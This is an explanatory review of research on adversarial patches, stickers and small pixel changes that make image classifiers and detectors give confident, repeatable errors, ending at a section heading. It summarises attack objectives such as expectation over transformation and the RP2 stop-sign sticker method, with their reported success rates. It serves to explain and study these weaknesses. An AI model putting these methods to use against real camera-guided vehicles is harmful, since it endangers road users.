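# Localised anomalies that cause confident, repeatable errors in neural networks: the evidence from adversarial patches and stickers

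## What a localised anomaly is and what a network's confidence means

In 2021 researchers at OpenAI taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it to an apple and ran a photo of the apple through CLIP, the company's image-recognition network. CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it did so with more confidence than it had given the correct label.

The piece of paper is a localised anomaly: a small, unusual region in an otherwise ordinary image. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings come from training on examples. One such region can be enough to make it give a wrong answer, sometimes with high confidence and every time the region is in view. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with adversarial patches, which are visible patterns confined to one region and optimised by computer to cause a chosen error. One printed sticker, for example,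 made a network label a banana on a table as a toaster. The effect matters in practice for cars, drones and robots that navigate by camera. Stickers, graffiti and damage also appear in front of these cameras, usually without anyone meaning harm.

### Point anomalies and localised anomalies

The word "anomaly" comes from a field that searches data for odd records, such as fraudulent payments or faulty engine readings. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of that field, sorted anomalies into three kinds:

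- A point anomaly is a single data instance that stands out from the rest of the data, such as a card payment far above the owner's normal spending.
- A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. A temperature of 35°F can be normal for a place in winter and an anomaly there in summer.
- A collective anomaly is a set of related instances that is odd as a set, even if each member looks normal. The survey's example is a heart trace that stays at an ordinary low value for too long.

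*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as any x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal data and τ is a small threshold. One of its examples of a point anomaly is an image of a damaged product, so the "point" is the whole image, even if the damage takes up only a corner. In most applications nobody knows p⁺, and for street scenes nobody can write it down, so calling a stickered sign an anomaly is a judgement about what the training images probably contained.

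A localised anomaly is a point anomaly whose unusual content lies in one small region. Take an ordinary image x, a pattern q, and a mask m that equals 1 inside the region and 0 everywhere else. The anomalous image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ q

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the mask covers 5% of the image, the other 95% of the pixels keep exactly the values they had. (In a real scene a sticker can also cast a shadow or change the camera's exposure, so the formula is slightly too clean.)

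Localised anomalies also differ in origin. A pattern that someone optimised against a network is an adversarial patch, and any other is an undesigned anomaly, such as graffiti, damage or a misplaced object. The "iPod" label is harder to classify. The researchers placed it to mislead the network but computed nothing to make it, and OpenAI pointed out that the trick takes only pen and paper. It counts as undesigned only in the sense that nobody optimised it, since the intent to mislead was deliberate.

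A point anomaly also differs from a lasting change in all of a network's inputs. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) distinguish single rare events from gradual distribution shift and study the latter. They simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, then added noise to its images or moved it to an airport missing from its training data. Their monitor needed an average of about 15 samples to flag the noise and about 22 to flag the new airport. That is quick for detecting a worn sensor, which someone can then replace, but a sticker may pass out of view before such a monitor has gathered enough evidence.

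### From pixels to a probability

A computer can represent a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. An image classifier is a network that gives one label to a whole image. It turns the list into an answer in three steps.

1. Successive layers convert the pixels into features, which are numbers that grow large when some pattern is present. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger structures such as a wheel or an ear.
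2. The last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. It multiplies every feature by a weight learned for that class and adds up the results: zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the list of features, wₖ the weights for class k and bₖ a constant.
3. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest logit is the network's answer, and the probability the network assigns to that class is its confidence. Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a photograph of an apple produces logits of 5, 2 and 0. Someone then adds a patch that raises the second logit to 10 and leaves the others unchanged.

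| Class | Logit without patch | Probability | Logit with patch | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 5 | about 95% | 5 | about 0.7% |
| Pear | 2 | about 5% | 10 | over 99% |
| Lemon | 0 | about 1% | 0 | under 0.01% |

The patch has left the apple's score at 5, but the probability of "apple" has fallen from 95% to less than 1% because softmax compares scores with one another. The ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: p₁/p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂). A lead of 5 points therefore always means odds of about 148 to 1 between the two classes. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and logits of −3, −8 and −8 give the first class 98.7%, even though all three logits are negative.

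Confidence therefore measures the gap between scores, not how familiar the input is. The three probabilities must add up to 100% whatever is in the picture, so the network divides that 100% among apple, pear and lemon even for a photograph of a kettle. An unfamiliar image may produce nearly equal logits and hence low confidence, but the formula does not guarantee it.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied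 by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. Unless two or more logits tie for the largest slope vₖ · x, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows linearly with α, and the confidence approaches 100% even if the input has become meaningless.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph cannot be moved indefinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this bound rules out arbitrarily high confidence. The theorem therefore does not explain why patches work, but it does show that high confidence is poor evidence that an input is familiar. Hein and colleagues also found that a modified training method lowered confidence far from the training data with little loss of ordinary accuracy, so the behaviour depends partly on training.

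Confidence can still be informative on average, a property called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. They found that a 110-layer network, tested on small photographs in 100 classes, was overconfident, with an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number, the temperature, cut the gap to 1.3 points. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found three recent designs underconfident on the kind of image they had trained on. Worsening image quality generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, and for one of the three designs the temperature correction made calibration worse on badly corrupted images.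 All these figures are averages over large sets of images, so they don't guarantee good calibration on the images an attacker picks. Temperature also doesn't change which class comes first. Dividing the patched logits in the table by 2 still leaves "pear" on top, at 92%.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network get it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes such inputs as similar to the originals, often so similar that people notice no change. Patches fit that description badly because anyone can see them, but attackers make them the same way, by searching for pixel values that move the logits in the desired direction.

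A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. In the fruit example, a targeted attacker who wants "pear" has to raise the pear logit above all the others. An untargeted attacker could instead lower the apple logit from 5 to 1, which leaves "pear" highest at its original score of 2. Both results count equally as errors, but the confidence in the second is only about 67%.

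Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate how a change in any pixel would alter any logit. NIST says the main reason for studying such attacks is to test against worst-case adversaries. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the network works. Some black-box attackers send the network many images and learn from its outputs. Others compute the attack on a different network, the surrogate, and then try it on the real one, a method called black-box transfer. A high white-box success rate shows that a weakness exists, but transfer experiments or tests on the product itself are needed to show whether an outsider could exploit it in a product whose network is secret.

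Someone who controls part of a network's training data can also plant a trigger that later causes repeatable errors. These errors originate in training, and NIST treats this as a separate attack called backdoor poisoning.

A classifier has to give an image one label, even if the image shows several things. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, suggest that training under this rule teaches a network to pick out the most salient item, which a patch can exploit by being more salient than any real object. The rule also makes the apple case less strange, because the picture contained both an apple and the word "iPod", and CLIP had to choose one label.

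A detector proposes many boxes within the image, scores each one, and reports those whose scores pass a threshold, with a label for each. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would give a patch its own label and that the patch would not affect the output for the rest of the image, though they did not test this. Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object such as a pedestrian or a sign, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there. The term "confident error" fits appearing attacks well, because the detector reports a score for the false object. After a successful hiding attack, the detector reports no box for the real object, so there is no score to quote.

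### Confident, repeatable, and able to change what a machine does

Experiments on patches and stickers measure three different properties, and a result for one often gets quoted as if it settled the others.

The confidence of an error can affect how the rest of a system responds. For example, Guo and colleagues write that if a self-driving car's detection network cannot confidently predict whether an obstacle is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake. In a system that relies on the confidence score, a wrong answer at 55% confidence might trigger this fallback, but one at 99% probably would not.

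An error is repeatable if it persists when the view and scene change. As the camera moves and the light changes, the same sticker produces different pixel values in every frame. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the researcher Anish Athalye described a study in which ordinary image transformations undid the attack and the network gave the right answer again. He also described how an attacker can overcome this with expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker does not know which view the camera will take but knows the likely range, and so optimises the pattern for its average effect over many random views from that range. Repeatability comes in degrees. A sticker on one stop sign has to work from many distances and angles but always on that sign, whereas a pattern meant for any scene must also work regardless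 of what else is in the picture.

The remaining property is an effect on behaviour. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an autonomous machine as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. A patch acts on "understand", and its effect still has to pass through "decide" and "act". Planning software may average over several frames or compare the camera with radar. The per-frame success rate, which is the share of video frames in which the attack causes the intended error, can therefore be a poor guide to system-level success, meaning a change in what the whole product displays or does. For example, an attack that works in 90% of frames may change nothing if the software discards the false object, but one that works in 10% may cause a crash if those frames come together just as the car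 should brake.

The results of a test can also depend on whether the network's output moves the machine. In an open-loop test, researchers run the network on recorded images, so its output doesn't affect the next image. In a closed loop, the output moves the machine, which changes what the camera records next. Hindy and colleagues' taxiing aircraft works in a closed loop. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and which way it points, and a controller steers by those estimates. One bad estimate would nudge the aircraft off the line, but the controller would steer it back if the next estimates were sound. If a patch kept biasing the estimates in the same direction, the controller would keep steering the wrong way. The drift could carry the patch out of view and end the attack, or bring it closer and strengthen the attack. Researchers can't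 tell which would happen from a recording made on the correct path.

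## Confident errors from small changes to digital images, 2013 to 2019

By the end of 2014, experiments had overturned two expectations that researchers held about accurate image classifiers before 2013. The first was that a change too small to see, made to an image similar to the training images, would not change the classifier's answer, because the image would still show the same object. The second was that the classifier would be unsure about images unlike anything in its training data.

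### Errors close to ordinary images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the first expectation by searching for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f(x) is the network's label for x, and ‖r‖ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Solving this problem exactly is too hard when the network is deep, so they used an approximate search that balanced keeping r small against getting the network to assign the label l.

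The search succeeded on every image they tried. One of their networks was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They made it label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also tested whether the errors were specific to a single training run. MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, was split into two halves, and a separate network was trained on each. Changes computed to fool one network caused the other to misclassify only 5.9% of images, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the changes were enlarged by roughly 60%, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. The two networks therefore shared part of the weakness, but the smallest changes mostly worked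 only on the network they were computed for. The paper's tables report error rates but not confidence.

Figures for confidence came a year later, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast J rises with each input, and the method moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises J. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.15% and 96.6% with ε = 0.1.

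A change of a quarter of the brightness range is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. The high average confidence therefore applies to visible changes. The paper's best-known picture, a photograph altered invisibly with ε = 0.007, is a single example. Training on altered digits cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was still 81.4%.

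### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained these errors with an argument that needs only a linear score, z = w · x + b, where w holds one weight for each input. Changing input i by δᵢ moves the score by the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. If no input may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from setting δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ), which makes every product positive:

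Δz = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · n · m

where n is the number of inputs and m the mean absolute weight. No single change exceeds ε, but their combined effect grows with n. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose that m is 0.01 and pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Inputs changed | Change to each | Movement of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible noise over the whole image | 150,528 | 1/255 | about 5.9 |
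| A region of 2%, about 32 × 32 pixels | about 3,010 | 0.5 | about 15 |
| One pixel | 3 | 0.5 | 0.015 |

In the earlier fruit example, the apple photograph had logits of 5 for "apple" and 2 for "pear". Adding 5.9 to the pear logit would put "pear" first with about 95% confidence, and adding 15 instead would raise that confidence above 99.99%. The sign of each change matters as well as its size, because 1/255 changes with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.015.

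The table also shows why changing a small visible region can have more effect than adding invisible noise to the whole image. The effect depends on the share of inputs changed multiplied by the change to each. This product is 0.01 for the region (2% of inputs, each changed by 0.5) and about 0.004 for the noise (all inputs, each changed by 1/255). At a change of 0.5 per input, a region covering 0.8% of the image would match the noise.

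This model is a simplification. A deep network is only roughly linear, and only near the original image, so the estimate is more reliable for changes of 1/255 than for changes of 0.5. A pixel that is already bright has little room to get brighter. The score for "apple" will usually change too, and the answer depends on the difference between the two scores. The model also assumes that every part of the image has equal influence.

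The fixed mean weight of 0.01 is another simplification. Under a standard method of setting a network's starting weights, the typical weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of inputs n grows, so the total effect grows with √n instead of n. Networks are still vulnerable with these smaller weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, with high probability, one gradient step flips a random convolutional network's choice between two classes. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The step's length is of the order of ‖x‖/√n, and for 150,528 inputs 1/√n is about 1/388. The result covers untrained networks with smooth units, which excludes the ReLU units common in practice.

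Goodfellow and colleagues had some direct evidence for their explanation. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence is high only near particular points in the space of images, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. However, the RBF network had poor accuracy on new images, and the researchers could not train deeper networks of this kind to work well.

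The linear argument explains the size of the effect better than it explains why training produces the particular weights that an attacker exploits. A newer proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to create adversarial examples, because changing one feature disturbs others. Networks trained on similar data developed similar overlaps, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues present this account as a complement to earlier explanations.

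### High confidence in meaningless images

Experiments in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) contradicted the second expectation, that a network would be unsure about images far from its training images. The experiments generated images by repeatedly making random alterations and keeping any image that received higher confidence for some class than all earlier images. One version altered pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other altered a formula that generated the whole picture, which tended to produce symmetry and repeated shapes.

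Both versions produced unrecognisable images that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to mislead with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

AlexNet's scores were averages over ten crops, taken from the centre and corners of each image and its mirror image. An average of 99% requires every crop to score at least 90%. The errors therefore had a modest form of repeatability, since they survived small shifts and mirroring, although nobody had designed the images to do this.

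Many patterned images contained part of an object from the class the network assigned. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been raising it even where a real object would not have them. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of an object. This matters for stickers because they can supply part of an object but not the whole.

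Some of the images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, to 20.7% of the images evolved to fool GoogLeNet. Retraining AlexNet with a new class for fooling images cut its median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same retraining failed to protect the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds.

Random noise could also cause confident errors without any breeding. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed it to an MNIST network, the network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. However, about half the noise values were negative, which real pixel values cannot be.

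The theorem by Hein and colleagues, introduced earlier, explains why inputs outside the normal range cause this trouble. It depends on the scaled input αx eventually staying in one of the network's linear regions. The proof of that step is short. Each ReLU unit has only two states, so there are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it. As α grows, αx travels outwards along a straight line. It cannot leave a region and return later, because convexity would then place the whole stretch in between inside that region. It therefore enters each region at most once and ends in one that it never leaves. There, the confidence in the class t with the largest slope vₖ · x is

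pₜ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−αgₖ + cₖ))

where the sum runs over the other classes, gₖ > 0 is the amount by which the slope of class k falls short, and cₖ is a constant. Every exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, so pₜ approaches 1.

If there are two rival classes, each with a slope gap of 2 and no constant term, the confidence is 79% at α = 1 and 99.5% at α = 3. Dividing the logits by a temperature only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence.

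A sticker keeps every pixel within the normal range and leaves most of the image alone, so the theorem does not cover it.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut every value above 1 back to 1 to get a valid image. On each of four datasets, normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. Networks can therefore be highly confident about meaningless images even when the pixel values are valid. But the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1, which puts roughly seven-eighths of the values at the maximum. The resulting image is mostly white, which makes it very different from a street scene with one odd patch.

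### One pixel, and one pattern for every image

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) limited the change to a single pixel, which could take any colour. They searched using differential evolution, describing each candidate by two coordinates and three colour values. The search began with 400 random candidates and ran for up to 100 rounds, combining old candidates into new ones and keeping whichever scored better. It needed only the network's output probabilities.

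On 500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the attack changed the labels that three networks gave to 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images. Average confidence in the wrong labels was between 54% and 60%. The paper's more widely quoted rate of 68.36% comes from another version of the dataset, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded images. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives even higher figures, 70.97% of images at 97.47% confidence, which the current version of the attack paper no longer supports.

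One-pixel changes caused fewer errors in larger images. On 150 ImageNet photographs, changing one pixel out of about 51,500 changed AlexNet's label in 16.04% of cases, with an average confidence of 22.91%. The confidence was low partly because the search tried only to lower the probability of the correct class, not to raise that of any other.

Su and colleagues argued that the build-up of many small changes might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. The success of one-pixel attacks gives this some support, because the linear model with average weights gives one pixel almost no influence. But most images withstood the attack, and the successful errors were not very confident. Both results would be expected if the vulnerable images already lay close to a boundary between classes, or contained a pixel with far more influence than average. Vulnerability to one-pixel attacks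 may also be partly separate from vulnerability to ordinary attacks. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to either kind may resist the other.

Later work has done little to settle how widely the result applies. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies and found that they relied too much on toy benchmarks and used too narrow a range of datasets. It still lists the vulnerability of transformers, a newer network design, as a topic for future research. One-pixel attacks are good evidence that a tiny region can change the label of a tiny image, but weak evidence about images from a car's camera.

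Earlier attackers had computed a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues instead looked for one faint pattern, v, that would change the label of most images when added to them. Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. If v does not yet change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and then shrinks v back to the permitted size. It repeats the pass until v works on enough of the images.

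The researchers computed patterns from 10,000 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tested them on 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. The pattern made for each of six networks changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of that network's labels. When applied to the other networks, the patterns changed between 39% and 74% of labels. Random patterns of similar strength changed about 10% of labels on the one network where the researchers tested them.

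"Universal adversarial perturbations" explains that a single pattern can change a network's labels for many images because those images are vulnerable in similar directions. For each image, the researchers computed the direction of the smallest change that would give it a different label. Most of these directions lay close to a small set of shared dimensions. A random pattern built from 100 of those dimensions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

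This was strong evidence that the errors could be repeated across scenes. However, the rates count any change of label and do not measure confidence. Many of the changed labels fell into a few dominant classes that the attacker had not chosen. The pattern also covered the whole image, so a person could not stick it on one object.

### Photographs of printed images

In most of these experiments the attacker fed altered pixels straight into the network. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the errors persisted after the images were printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the network Inception v3, printed them, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the cropped results to the same network. They did not design the changes for printing.

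They compared three methods. The fast method was the single step described above. A basic iterative method took many smaller steps away from the correct class, and a third took small steps towards the class the network considered least likely. For each condition they used 102 images, chosen either at random or because the network classified them correctly before the change and wrongly afterwards, with at least 80% confidence in its top answer.

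The table gives the share of errors that disappeared after printing and photographing, for changes of at most 16 on a scale of 255.

| Method | Random images | Images with confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one step | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative, away from the correct class | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

For randomly chosen images, the network correctly classified 36.4% of the photographs of prints altered by the fast method, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of unaltered prints. The third method was the most effective when the images stayed on a computer, reducing accuracy to 1%, but the least effective once they were printed, when accuracy rose back to 60%.

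With both iterative methods, choosing images with confident errors made the errors less likely to survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these methods reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values, which printing destroys. A confident error on a computer may therefore not recur once the image is printed. In separate tests on a computer, changes of brightness and contrast undid few errors, while blur, noise and image compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of those from the iterative methods.

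They also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different network, and the app misclassified them. This demonstrated black-box transfer, but they did not measure a success rate.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a later repeat in which printing destroyed the effect of ordinary digital changes, including those from the fast method. Changes computed to allow for the distortions of printing reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. It is unclear why the fast method worked after printing in 2016 but not in 2024, though the two experiments at least used different phone cameras. Both results are consistent with an attacker doing much better by planning for the camera.

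The 2016 test conditions also made the attack easier. The researchers photographed the pages indoors, from roughly straight ahead, and software used markers in the corners to straighten and crop each picture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, points out that the prints seemed to work only with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. A camera on a moving car records a sign from many distances and angles, without markers to straighten the image.

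## Stickers on stop signs and the dispute over moving cameras, 2017 to 2019

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera would make most printed adversarial examples harmless. They reasoned that a car approaching a stop sign sees it from many distances, and that a pattern that fools a network at one distance tends to fail at others. If the network is right in most frames, the car can take a majority vote over recent frames and still stop. Over the next two years several groups built signs that fooled networks from moving cars, and the dispute shifted to which networks these signs fooled and how visible the changes had to be.

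### Patterns made for a single view

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car and cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign. To hide the sign from YOLO, a detector that processes each image in a single pass, they altered the crops with three older methods: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and the slow search from 2013. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized sign. The table shows how many of the printed signs YOLO found.

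| Printed sign | Found from 0.5 m | Found from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| Slow search | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones, which suggests the attack had stopped working. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

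Distance did not always weaken a pattern. Lu and colleagues also used the fast method to make signs that would fool a separate traffic-sign classifier. From 0.5 metres, YOLO found 47% of these signs, compared with 67% of the matching unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 7% and 30%. The researchers attributed this to the coarser patterns, which a camera can pick up from further away, and concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

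They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The altered signs rarely caused an error. YOLO labelled one a "sports ball" in two frames and identified it correctly in all the others.

Every pattern in these tests was optimised for a single view. The attack on YOLO was also crude, because it pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero, including the box coordinates, and the researchers acknowledged that this may have weakened it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a pattern made for one view fails in others, but they did not test patterns made for many views. Lu and colleagues asked whether such patterns could work. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

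### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), the method described earlier. Its objective is

maximise over x′: E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original image or surface, x′ the altered one, and y the wrong label the attacker wants. The function t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E is the average over a chosen range of transformations. P is the probability the network gives to y. The term d measures how different x and x′ look, in a colour space designed to match human perception, and λ sets the penalty for a visible difference. An ordinary attack is the special case in which t leaves the image unchanged.

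The logarithm favours patterns that work in every view. With two views, a pattern that gives the wrong label 99% probability in one and 1% in the other has an average log-probability of −2.31, while a pattern that gives it 50% in both has a higher average, −0.69. The optimisation therefore gives up some confidence in the best view to avoid failing in the worst.

At each step, the algorithm draws a fresh batch of random views, works out how the pattern should change to do better in each, and adjusts it in the average direction of those changes. This also works for solid objects because, once a pose is fixed, every pixel in a rendered picture is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant. The algorithm can therefore calculate how each surface colour affects the network's answer.

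Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on a computer, using the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scale, rotation, position, lighting and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of views. For 200 simulated solid objects, the average was 83.4%, and the rate varied much more between objects.

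They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network had labelled unaltered prints of both correctly every time.

| Object | Randomly chosen target | Labelled as target | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. The turtle's second most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster". These figures are shares of photographs, so they measure repeatability, not confidence.

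The turtle showed that one pattern could fool a classifier from almost any angle, but it was much weaker evidence about distance. The optimisation for the printed objects covered camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 units, over which an object's apparent size changes by a factor of only 1.2, whereas a sign's apparent size grows fivefold as a car approaches from 25 metres to 5. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the object, so covering a car's whole approach would probably make the pattern more visible.

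### Stickers fitted to photographs of real signs

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had already printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition network or pass as someone else (*Accessorize to a crime*, 2016). They had full access to most of the networks they attacked. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the photographs were portraits taken from straight ahead, so the frames did not have to work across a wide range of views.

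Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, aimed for road signs seen from a car. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a change δ to the surface of a sign:

minimise over δ: λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y\*) ]

- M is the mask, which confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The attacker cannot alter the background, and a mask shaped like graffiti makes the change less suspicious. The first term penalises large changes within the mask.
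- NPS is a non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adapted from the eyeglass work. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to every colour the printer can produce, and it then adds up the results. A printable colour adds nothing, because one of its distances is zero.
- The last term averages over images xᵢ of the sign. J is the loss, which is low when the network f gives the attacker's label y\*. The function Tᵢ turns and scales the pattern to match the sign's position in each image.

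The images xᵢ included real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light, as well as artificially cropped and brightened versions. EOT used only artificial transformations, which Eykholt and colleagues argued can miss physical effects that photographs capture.

They attacked two classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with US stop signs in place of German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. Both attacks were white-box. The target was "speed limit 45" for the US classifier and "speed limit 80" for the German one.

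The lab test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60° from straight ahead. The widest angles were used only at close range, and all photographs from beyond 20 feet were straight on. For the road test, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, filmed it with a phone and used every tenth frame. In both tests they cropped each image to the sign by hand. They counted an error only if the classifier correctly identified an unaltered sign from the same position.

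| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab positions with target label | Average confidence in those positions | Road frames with target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US | 100% | 62% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US | 67% | 56% | not tested |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 90% | 87.5% |

The black and white stickers fooled the US classifier from every lab position, but its confidence ranged from 37% to 79%. The German classifier made the intended error less often and was far more confident when it did. A poster that altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign showed that an error can recur across views at low confidence. It produced the label "stop" in 73% of positions, at an average confidence of only 32%.

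RP2 also worked on Inception v3, a network its inventors had not built. A single sticker made the network label a microwave oven as a phone in nine of ten photographs.

### Why ordinary detectors still saw the signs

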